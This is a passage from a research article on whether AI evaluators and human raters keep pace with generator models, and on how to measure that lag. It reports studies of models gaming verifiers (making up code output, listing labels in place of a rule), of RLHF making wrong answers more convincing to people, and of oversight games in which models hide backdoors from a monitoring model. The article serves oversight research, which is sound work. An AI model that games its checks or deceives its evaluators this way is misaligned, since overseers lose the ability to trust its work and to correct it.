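Here $d$ measures how far the selected outputs are from what the generator normally writes, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

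Because $d$ grows slowly with N, the decline is gradual. If the gold score peaked at N = 100, losing the whole gain would take about five million samples. The decline in the table above is much steeper because no right answer there can outscore the rare error. In reinforcement learning, $d$ grows faster because each update starts from a generator that earlier updates have already changed, but the score also peaks at a larger $d$.

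One of their findings counts against the idea that stronger generators exploit a fixed evaluator more, though it comes from a single comparison of two old models. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between the two reward models' scores was also about the same for both.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Their formula also includes the amount of preference data used to train the smaller reward models and explains at least 97% of the variation in their results.

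Experiments that use a gold evaluator can reveal only the errors it catches, as *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows. The study used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate it. Generators trained on scores from small judges that did not reason first showed the pattern from 2022. Generators trained with small judges that did reason first scored very well with the gold judge, but by writing outputs that deceived it too. One eight-billion-parameter generator beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in a public creative writing test judged by GPT-4.1.

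### Does training make approved errors more common?

In theory, training needn't favor wrong answers over right ones. An idealized form of reinforcement learning multiplies the probability of every approved answer to a question by the same factor, so the share of errors among approved answers stays the same as in the generator's original output. Suppose a generator gives the right answer 60% of the time, a wrong but approved answer 20% of the time, and rejected answers the other 20%. Once training has removed the rejected answers, the generator gives the right answer 75% of the time and the wrong one 25%. The wrong answer is more common than before, but it made up a quarter of the approved answers before training too.

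Real training adjusts parameters that affect the answers to many questions at once. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested the effect of this by training a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, a checker approved the right answer and one specific wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared a wrong answer but kept the checker's error rate constant.

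Before training, about 13% of approved answers were wrong. After training, the average was 2.5% when the checker approved each wrong answer on only one problem, and 16% when it approved the same wrong answer on all 64. The model learned to avoid a wrong answer everywhere if the checker rejected it on many other problems, but learned to give it if the checker approved it on every problem. The 16% isn't clearly an increase, because the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%, but with a higher learning rate the share rose by 60 points on average. Li and colleagues also found that two corrections to the checker could remove the same number of errors but lead to accuracies up to 38 points apart.

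In larger models too, the effect of checker errors depends on their type. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to seven billion parameters on arithmetic, using a checker with deliberate faults. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. When the checker approved any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write Python code and make up its output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) gives the resulting accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for an accurate checker. A checker that approved any answer containing "Certainly" did less damage, with accuracy levelling off at 64.3%, because the models could add the word and still do the arithmetic.

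Gupta and Joshi review 58 studies and conclude that errors do the most harm when the generator can learn to trigger them. Some real faults have had little effect. In one study, incomplete software tests raised the training reward by eight points without changing accuracy on new problems. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a generator used a Qwen model.

Recent models exploit some weak checks. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east", but the verifier checked only whether the rule gave the right label for each train. GPT-5 and other models trained with automatic checkers sometimes listed the labels instead. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which didn't have this training, never did. These models differ in other ways, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that the training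 was responsible. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It trained a four-billion-parameter model with verifiers that were too lenient, while an exact verifier scored every output. In every repetition, training with one of the lenient verifiers led to a lower true reward than training with the exact verifier, and the difference was significant in most repetitions.

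### Training that makes errors convincing to people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback could teach generators to exploit human weaknesses in the same way. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having people judge outputs from before and after training. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a program. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 points, but correctness barely improved. On questions that the generator got wrong both before and after training, people caught the errors less often after training.

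| Task and source of reward | Errors caught before training | Errors caught after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for the task | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions, general reward model | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

After training, wrong answers had more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Wrong programs were harder to read but often passed all the tests people wrote for them.

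The question-answering results are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that major bugs made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. The reward model never saw the text the questions were about, and the generator usually saw too little of it to find the answer, so the generator could earn more reward by sounding convincing but rarely by answering correctly. The original researchers defend these limits as realistic because people with little time can't check long texts either.

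When Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the question experiments, training improved accuracy and they found no sign of the original effect. But they also used a newer generator and didn't repeat the human tests, so their result doesn't show that ordinary training never makes errors more convincing. They didn't rerun the programming experiment, where some of the problem descriptions had also been cut short.

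In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), reinforcement learning from human feedback greatly increased the share of a model's responses that got the top satisfaction rating, to more than 80%. In a test about shopping advice, the model also used more empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague wording and true but misleading statements. This shows that satisfaction and misleading language can rise together, but not that people became worse at catching factual errors.

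### Later checks

Developers can remove many of the missed errors by checking approved outputs again with a good second evaluator. In the earlier example, 7.6% of the stronger generator's approved outputs were wrong. A second evaluator with the same acceptance rate, a catch rate of 80% and mistakes independent of the first evaluator's would reduce this to 1.7%. If its catch rate were only 30%, the share would fall to 5.7%. If it missed exactly the same errors as the first evaluator, it would remove none of them.

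AI judges often miss the same errors. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On the science questions of GPQA, however, the extra verdicts reduced that share by a quarter. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the kind of output that deceived the gold judge also deceived GPT-4.1. Both models are from OpenAI, so a second judge from the same company may be a poor check.

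A check with better information is more promising. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that training records generally aren't enough to identify which approved outputs are wrong. But when they audited some outputs for correctness and used the results to adjust training, approved errors fell and correctness rose.

The audits may have to be frequent. Gupta and Joshi report that in arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using a fully accurate checker on every tenth training step turned a permanent shortfall into a delay. Preventing collapse required an accurate check on every second step, and even then the generator kept using the trick. Repairing the evaluator can also help. In another study Gupta and Joshi review, training a judge on tricks that had fooled it prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge, but a new search found other tricks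 that worked 9% to 31% of the time.

### Which statistic matters for each use

A single accuracy score isn't enough for any of these uses.

| Use of the evaluator | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Ranking models | Acceptance rate and catch rate for each model separately |
| Filtering outputs | Share of approved outputs that are wrong, at the generator's current accuracy |
| Best-of-N selection | Share of right answers among the selected outputs, at the N in use |
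| Training | Both rates on the generator's own outputs throughout training, and which errors earn the most reward |

As with the hard pairs, a ranking goes wrong when the evaluator misses more of one model's errors than of another's. Suppose model A is right 70% of the time and model B 65%, and the evaluator accepts 95% of right answers from both. If it catches 80% of both models' errors, it approves 72.5% of A's answers and 68.8% of B's, and ranks them correctly. If it still catches 80% of A's errors but only 30% of B's, it approves 86.3% of B's answers and ranks B well ahead of A.

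When an evaluator's errors are random, $a + c - 1$ determines the strength of the learning signal, where $a$ is the share of correct answers it accepts and $c$ is the share of wrong answers it catches. If $a$ is 95% and $c$ drops from 80% to 30%, the signal falls from 0.75 to 0.25, so in theory training takes three times as long. At zero the generator learns nothing, and below zero it learns to prefer wrong answers.

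This statistic can't predict what happens when a generator learns to trigger particular errors, because the catch rate then falls during training. A reward model's benchmark accuracy also predicts training results poorly. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both types of error on the generator's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted measure of correctness alongside the reward.

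## How to measure the lag across model generations

To measure the lag, researchers have to vary the generator and the evaluator separately. A fixed benchmark such as JudgeBench shows how evaluators improve, but not how their task changes as generators improve. Comparing an old benchmark with a new one doesn't help much, because the problems, labels and scoring rules usually change along with the generators.

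### A table of generators and evaluators

The simplest design is a table with a row for each evaluator and a column for each generator. The first column shows how well evaluators from several dates judge one generator's errors, and an ordinary benchmark stops there. Each later generator adds a column, and every evaluator judges the errors in all of them. Pandit and colleagues produced a small table of this kind when they had three models grade one another's proofs, but all three models came out in mid-2025.

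Release dates are better than capability scores for ordering the table because the dates are exact. The capability index from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score. It gives GPT-5.5 Pro 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 161.0, each with an interval more than 11 points wide. GPT-4 led the index for about a year from March 2023, but no later model has led for much more than three months. The fairest "same-date" evaluator is therefore the best one available on the day a generator comes out, and a study that added one generator a year would miss several leaders.

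Each cell of the table gives the share of errors an evaluator catches at a fixed false-alarm rate, such as 5%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the evaluator rejects. Fixing it prevents an evaluator from scoring higher just by rejecting more outputs.

Comparing results at the same rate of false rejections can change the measured lag a great deal. On Hard2Verify, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 62% of the wrong steps in its own proofs and 25% of those in GPT-5's, but it also rejected 4.1% of its own correct steps and only 1.5% of GPT-5's. If it had rejected 5% of the correct steps in both cases, it would have caught about 65% of the wrong steps in its own proofs and 44% in GPT-5's, a fall of 21 points instead of 37. This estimate assumes that the judge's underlying scores for correct and wrong steps follow bell curves of equal width.

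With a reward model, researchers can adjust the cutoff until the model rejects 5% of correct outputs. A judge that answers only yes or no first needs a graded score, such as its stated confidence or the share of repeated checks that reject the output. Researchers should reset the cutoff for each generator, since Iyengar's results show that a cutoff can go out of date.

The last two rows are for people, with and without AI help. People have no release date, so each round needs new participants with similar expertise, the same tools and the same amount of time. Participants with AI help use the best AI evaluator available when the generator was released.

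The numbers in the following table are invented. Each AI evaluator is the best one available in its month, and all the catch rates are at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Evaluator | Errors by generator of month 0 | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, month 0 | 66% | 54% | 43% | 34% |
| AI, month 6 | 81% | 68% | 57% | 47% |
| AI, month 12 | 87% | 78% | 70% | 61% |
| AI, month 18 | 90% | 83% | 77% | 72% |
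| AI, month 24 | 92% | 86% | 79% | 75% |
| AI, month 30 | 93% | 88% | 82% | 77% |
| People alone | 60% | 52% | 45% | 38% |
| People with same-date AI help | 72% | 72% | 71% | 68% |

### Three readings of the same table

A benchmark built in month 0 would show only the first column of results, where AI evaluators' catch rate rises from 66% to 93%. The whole table allows three other measurements.

The same-date catch rate, on the diagonal of the table, is the share of a generator's errors that the best evaluator catches on the day the generator comes out. The aging loss, read along an evaluator's row, is how much its catch rate falls on newer generators. The catch-up time, read down a generator's column, is the number of months until some evaluator reaches a set catch rate on that generator's errors.

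| Generator | Same-date catch rate | Aging loss of its same-date evaluator after six months | Catch-up time to 80% | Catch-up time to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 66% | 12 points | 6 months | 6 months |
| Month 6 | 68% | 11 points | 12 months | 6 months |
| Month 12 | 70% | 9 points | 18 months | 6 months |
| Month 18 | 72% | Unknown | More than 12 months | 6 months |

The same-date catch rate rises by six points, so evaluators seem to be slowly gaining on generators. The aging loss is large, with the month-0 evaluator's catch rate falling from 66% to 34%, but newer evaluators age a little more slowly. The catch-up time to 80%, however, triples. This could happen if each new generator made more errors that evaluators are slow to learn to recognize, while evaluators got better at catching the rest immediately. With a target of 75%, the catch-up time doesn't change, so researchers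 should choose the target before they see the results.

The same-date catch rate matters to a developer who replaces the evaluator with every new generator, while the aging loss matters to one who keeps the old evaluator. Someone who has stored a generator's approved work can use the catch-up time to determine how long to wait before a new check would find most of the errors.

In the invented table, people with AI help catch six points more than the AI evaluator alone at month 0, but four points less at month 18. By then, they would be overruling the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

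### Collecting the errors

Each round needs new problems whose solutions neither the generators nor the evaluators could have seen in training. Older generators should attempt them too. Researchers can then compare the generators' errors on the same problems, as Zhou and colleagues did, without mistaking a harder batch of problems for subtler errors.

The test should use errors that generators make on their own, because how hard planted errors are to detect depends on the model that plants them. Sampling one answer per problem and keeping it whether it is right or wrong also avoids the selection effect in JudgeBench, which kept only questions that its generator got right on some attempts and wrong on others.

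Getting reliable labels is the hardest part of measuring the lag. Proof checkers, thorough software tests and results hidden from the evaluators provide labels that don't depend on anyone's ability to spot the error. For other outputs, researchers can wait and label them again when better evaluators or more evidence become available. Suppose a round has 1,000 known errors and an evaluator caught 750 of them. A year later, new checks find another 250 errors that everyone had missed, and the catch rate drops from 75% to 60%. The newest round has had the least time for such discoveries, so its catch rate will tend to be too high. A fair comparison would use the labels each round had after the same amount of time, such as one year.

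Some outputs will remain impossible to judge. Excluding them, as ProcessBench did with some solutions, can make evaluators look better than they are, so researchers should report what share of outputs could not be judged. If that share grows across model generations, it would suggest that checking is falling behind.

Differences in computing budget can easily hide a lag or create one. Longer reasoning raised GPT-5's balanced F1 on Hard2Verify by almost ten points, more than many researchers would hope to detect between generations. The judge should therefore have the same budget in every cell of the table. The unit matters because the price of computation falls over time. One version of the table could allow the judge a fixed sum of money per output, and another a fixed share of what the generator spent.

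Finally, some outputs should be selected from many candidates, because the outputs shown to users or used in training often are. A generator could write 64 answers to each problem, and a reward model that isn't in the table could pick the one it scores highest. The selected answers that are wrong should go in a separate table, because mixing them with ordinary errors would make the catch rate depend on the proportion of each.

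### How many errors a round needs

Suppose that researchers want to detect a fall in the catch rate from 75% to 70% between two generations. They accept a 5% risk of a false positive and want 80% power, which is the probability of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of independent errors they need from each generation is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2},$$

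where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two catch rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen risk and power. With 0.75 and 0.70, the result is about 1,250.

Errors in the same solution aren't independent, since later ones often rely on the first. If each flawed solution has $m$ errors and the verdicts on them have a correlation of $\rho$, the required number grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With five errors per solution and a correlation of 0.3 between them, researchers would need 2.2 times as many errors, or 2,750 from 550 flawed solutions. Counting only the first error in each solution avoids this correlation but requires 1,250 flawed solutions. On Hard2Verify, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about 181 wrong steps. With that many from each of two generations, researchers could reliably detect a fall of about 13 points if the errors were independent, or about 20 points if they were correlated as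 above.

Better generators make these numbers harder to reach. A generator that is right 80% of the time has to answer 6,250 problems to produce 1,250 independent errors, and one that is right 95% of the time has to answer 25,000. Harder problems reduce the number of attempts needed, but their solutions take longer to label. Hard2Verify's annotators needed 90 minutes per solution. At that rate, labeling 1,250 flawed solutions would take almost 1,900 hours, plus the time spent on correct ones.

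The false-alarm rate also adds uncertainty, because researchers have to estimate the cutoff from a sample of correct outputs. If the scores follow bell curves as before, a true false-alarm rate of 6% instead of 5% would raise the catch rate from 70% to about 73%. With 2,500 correct outputs and 1,250 errors from each generation, the chance of detecting a five-point fall in the catch rate would be about 46%. Increasing the correct outputs to 10,000 per generation would raise that chance to about 69%. A good generator produces plenty of correct outputs, but evaluators still have to judge all of them.

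Comparing two evaluators on the same errors requires a much smaller sample. If they disagree on 15% of the errors, a sample of about 470 is enough to detect a five-point difference with the same power, because errors that both catch or both miss don't affect the comparison.

The catch-up time is more sensitive to sampling error. In the invented table, the month-24 evaluator catches 79% of the month-12 generator's errors. With 1,250 errors, the margin of error is about two points, so the evaluator's true rate may well be above 80%, which would make the catch-up time 12 months instead of 18. Testing many evaluators also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If ten evaluators all had a true catch rate of 78% and their results varied independently, the best would score almost 80% on average. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the best evaluator on half of the errors and measuring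 its catch rate on the other half.

### Linking rounds with item response theory

When each round uses fresh problems, a change in the catch rate could come from the new problems or the new models. The usual solution is to repeat some old items in each round. These anchor items let researchers compare new and old evaluators on the same material.

Changing the test tasks can substantially change the estimate of a model's ability, even when the model stays the same. When METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, updated its pool of tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The old and new pools overlapped a lot, so METR could compare them and conclude that the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

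Item response theory is a statistical method from educational testing that separates the ability of test-takers from the difficulty of questions. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability that evaluator $m$ judges item $n$ correctly is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m - b_n)}},$$

where $\theta_m$ is the evaluator's ability and $b_n$ is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the probability is 50%. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) applies this formula to language models that grade students' answers.

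Suppose the anchor errors that link two rounds all have a difficulty of 0. An old evaluator catches 73% of them and a new one 88%, which correspond to abilities of 1 and 2. The new evaluator catches 62% of a new generator's errors, so those errors have a difficulty of about 1.5. The model predicts that the old evaluator would catch 38% of them, even if nobody has tested it on them.

Anchors stop working if they leak into training data, and the leak makes the lag look worse than it is. If the new evaluator had memorized some of them and caught 95% instead of 88%, the new generator's errors would appear to have a difficulty of 2.4, and the old evaluator's predicted catch rate would fall to 19%. An old open-weight evaluator is a useful safeguard, because researchers can run the same model on both sets of errors. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) links the parts of a test in this way,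 by running the same models on every part. This method is rarely practical with people, who can't all answer thousands of questions.

Epoch AI's capability index shows how far the method can go with an incomplete table. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a related model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible combinations. They gave each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty:

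$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. As capability increases from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. So equal percentage-point gains on two judging benchmarks could represent very different gains in capability.

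The scale has no natural zero or unit, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. An index for evaluators could assign fixed scores to two old open-weight judges in the same way. It could also include human baselines, as *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* does.

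Ho and colleagues describe two problems with their model that would also matter for evaluators. They think it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models have done well on them yet. It would likely overestimate the difficulty of catching the newest generator's errors for the same reason. The model also assumes that one number captures ability, although Claude models did better than it predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one with images.

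With evaluators, the single number could hide the effect researchers are looking for. If each item has the same difficulty for every evaluator, a new generator's errors lower all the evaluators' catch rates by the same amount on the statistical model's scale. But on Hard2Verify, Claude Sonnet 4 did much worse on GPT-5's errors than on its own, while GPT-5 did about equally well on both sets. Researchers should use the statistical model to link rounds, but measure the important evaluator-generator pairs directly and check where the model's predictions fail.

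Stanford's AIMS Lab has already fitted a Rasch model to JudgeBench, using 2,897 responses from 19 judges to the 350 pairs under four conditions. The model predicted individual held-out verdicts moderately well, with an AUC of 0.747. This means that about 75% of the time, it gave a randomly chosen correct verdict a higher predicted chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, compared with 50% for guessing.

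However, each pair has only about eight responses on average, so the standard error of its difficulty is at least 0.7. If a judge has an estimated 50% chance of getting a pair right, the true chance could easily be 33% or 67%. Averaging over 100 anchors would reduce the error to about 0.07. One judge's verdicts were either all right or all wrong, so the model couldn't assign it a finite ability. Other applications have far more data. Metabench, for example, used more than 5,000 records of language models, according to *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026).

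The same work mentions using item response theory to find faulty labels. If weak evaluators catch a labeled error more often than strong ones do, the label may be wrong and would be worth rechecking. But the JudgeBench analysis can't measure the lag, because all its pairs come from one old generator.

### A time horizon for judging

METR's time horizon expresses a generator's ability as a length of time. Researchers record how long people take to complete each task in a set. They then fit a curve that predicts the generator's chance of success from the logarithm of that time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

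*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months by November 2026.

An evaluator could have a judging horizon, the task length at which its catch rate falls to a set level, again at a fixed false-alarm rate. If the level is 75%, $t$ is the task length and $h$ is the judging horizon, the catch rate $c$ could follow

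$$\ln\frac{c}{1-c} = \ln 3 - \beta \log_2\frac{t}{h},$$

where $\beta$ determines how much judging suffers each time the task length doubles. With a horizon of four hours and $\beta = 0.32$, an evaluator would catch 85% of errors in one-hour tasks, 75% in four-hour tasks and 61% in 16-hour tasks.

The growth rates would then show whether evaluators are keeping up. Suppose the generator's and the evaluator's horizons are both four hours today, but the generator's doubles every 3.6 months and the evaluator's every five months. In a year, the generator's horizon will be about 40 hours and the evaluator's about 21. The evaluator will need another 4.7 months to reach 40 hours, and this delay will grow by 4.7 months each year. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months but the evaluator's started at two hours, the evaluator would always be 3.6 months behind, even though the gap between their horizons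 would grow from two hours to about 20 within a year.

Comparing the two four-hour figures means little by itself, because 50% success and a 75% catch rate are different standards. Growth rates are also more reliable than the lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reanalyzed METR's results, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

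Human time may also be a poor guide to how difficult an error is to catch. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. It is therefore much easier for a model to move from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours. A judging horizon would be very unstable in a range where difficulty barely changes with human time. If $\beta$ were a tenth as large as in the example, a two-point change in the catch rate would change the horizon about tenfold.

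Researchers should also record how long a person takes to check each task. Some four-hour tasks have an answer that anyone can confirm in a minute, while others take longer to check than to do. The errors should come from the best generators available at each date, since a weak generator's failures on a long task may be obvious to any evaluator.

A catch rate of 75% would be too low for many safety uses, but higher levels are difficult to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does not report a 99% horizon for generators because doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. A 99% judging horizon would have the same problems.

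Existing benchmarks have some of the data needed to measure a judging horizon. TRAVERSE, the benchmark by Rahman and colleagues, has long agent runs with labeled mistakes, but it would need human completion times. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tests whether judges can tell success from failure in long computer tasks. It uses recordings of people, which could supply completion times but not the errors that successive AI generators make.

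Tasks without checkable answers would be harder to include, though they may be where judges are weakest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in one of METR's November 2026 tests. A single result doesn't show whether the difference is growing.

### Existing studies of aging judges and stronger opponents

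Singh and colleagues have come closest to filling in the table. They sorted nine open-weight generators into an older, weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. They then trained three judges on one group's answers and tested them on both, using the same questions for the two groups. The table shows the both-orders accuracy of their largest judge, built from Mistral-24B, on questions it hadn't seen in training.

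| Judge trained on | Older generators' answers | Newer generators' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Older generators' answers | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| Newer generators' answers | 68.5% | 71.1% |

The judge trained on older answers lost 6.2 points on answers from newer generators. When the developer retrained it for each group, accuracy barely changed, from 71.4% to 71.1%. Two smaller judges trained by the same method lost three to four points without retraining and gained one to four with it. So the aging loss and the same-date result can disagree in real data. Without retraining, every judge did worse on the newer answers, whatever its training method, though some lost less than a point. Losses were smaller on MMLU-Pro's exam questions.

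The experiment has two groups instead of a series of release dates, so it can't measure how long a judge takes to catch up. The retrained judge also uses the same base model with new training data, whereas a developer could switch to a better model. Every pair contains one right answer, so the test doesn't show how many errors a judge would catch when grading answers one at a time. For each generator, Singh and colleagues kept only the questions that it answered at least once correctly and at least once incorrectly in 20 attempts, which made up between 36% and 65% of the mathematics problems. This excludes problems that a generator got wrong every time, where its errors may be hardest to catch.

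Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight changes with general ability. They had models play four games in which one side, the Guard, tries to stop or detect what the other side, the Houdini, is doing. In one game, the Houdini hides a backdoor in a program and the Guard inspects the code. Every Guard played every Houdini, so the results form a table of win rates much like a table of evaluators and generators.

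From these win rates they calculated Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The probability that a Guard with rating $E_G$ beats a Houdini with rating $E_H$ is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

This is the Rasch model in different units, where one unit of ability equals about 174 Elo points. Engels and colleagues then compared each rating with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between chatbots.

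The results depended on the game. In debates on one set of questions, better judges won more often, but better debaters did not. In the backdoor game, the Houdini's rating rose more steeply with general ability than the Guard's. Engels and colleagues also estimated how often oversight would succeed if the stronger model were 400 general Elo points above the Guard, assuming the best possible chain of intermediate models, each overseeing the next. The success rate was 51.7% for debate and 9.4% to 13.5% for the other three games.

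These games order models by ability instead of release date, so they can't give a lag in months. The Houdini is also trying to win, which makes the results more relevant to deliberate deception than to ordinary mistakes. A win rate also doesn't always measure how hard a flaw is to catch. Stronger models won the backdoor game more often mainly because more of their backdoors worked. The Guards were no more likely to miss a working backdoor if a stronger model had written it.
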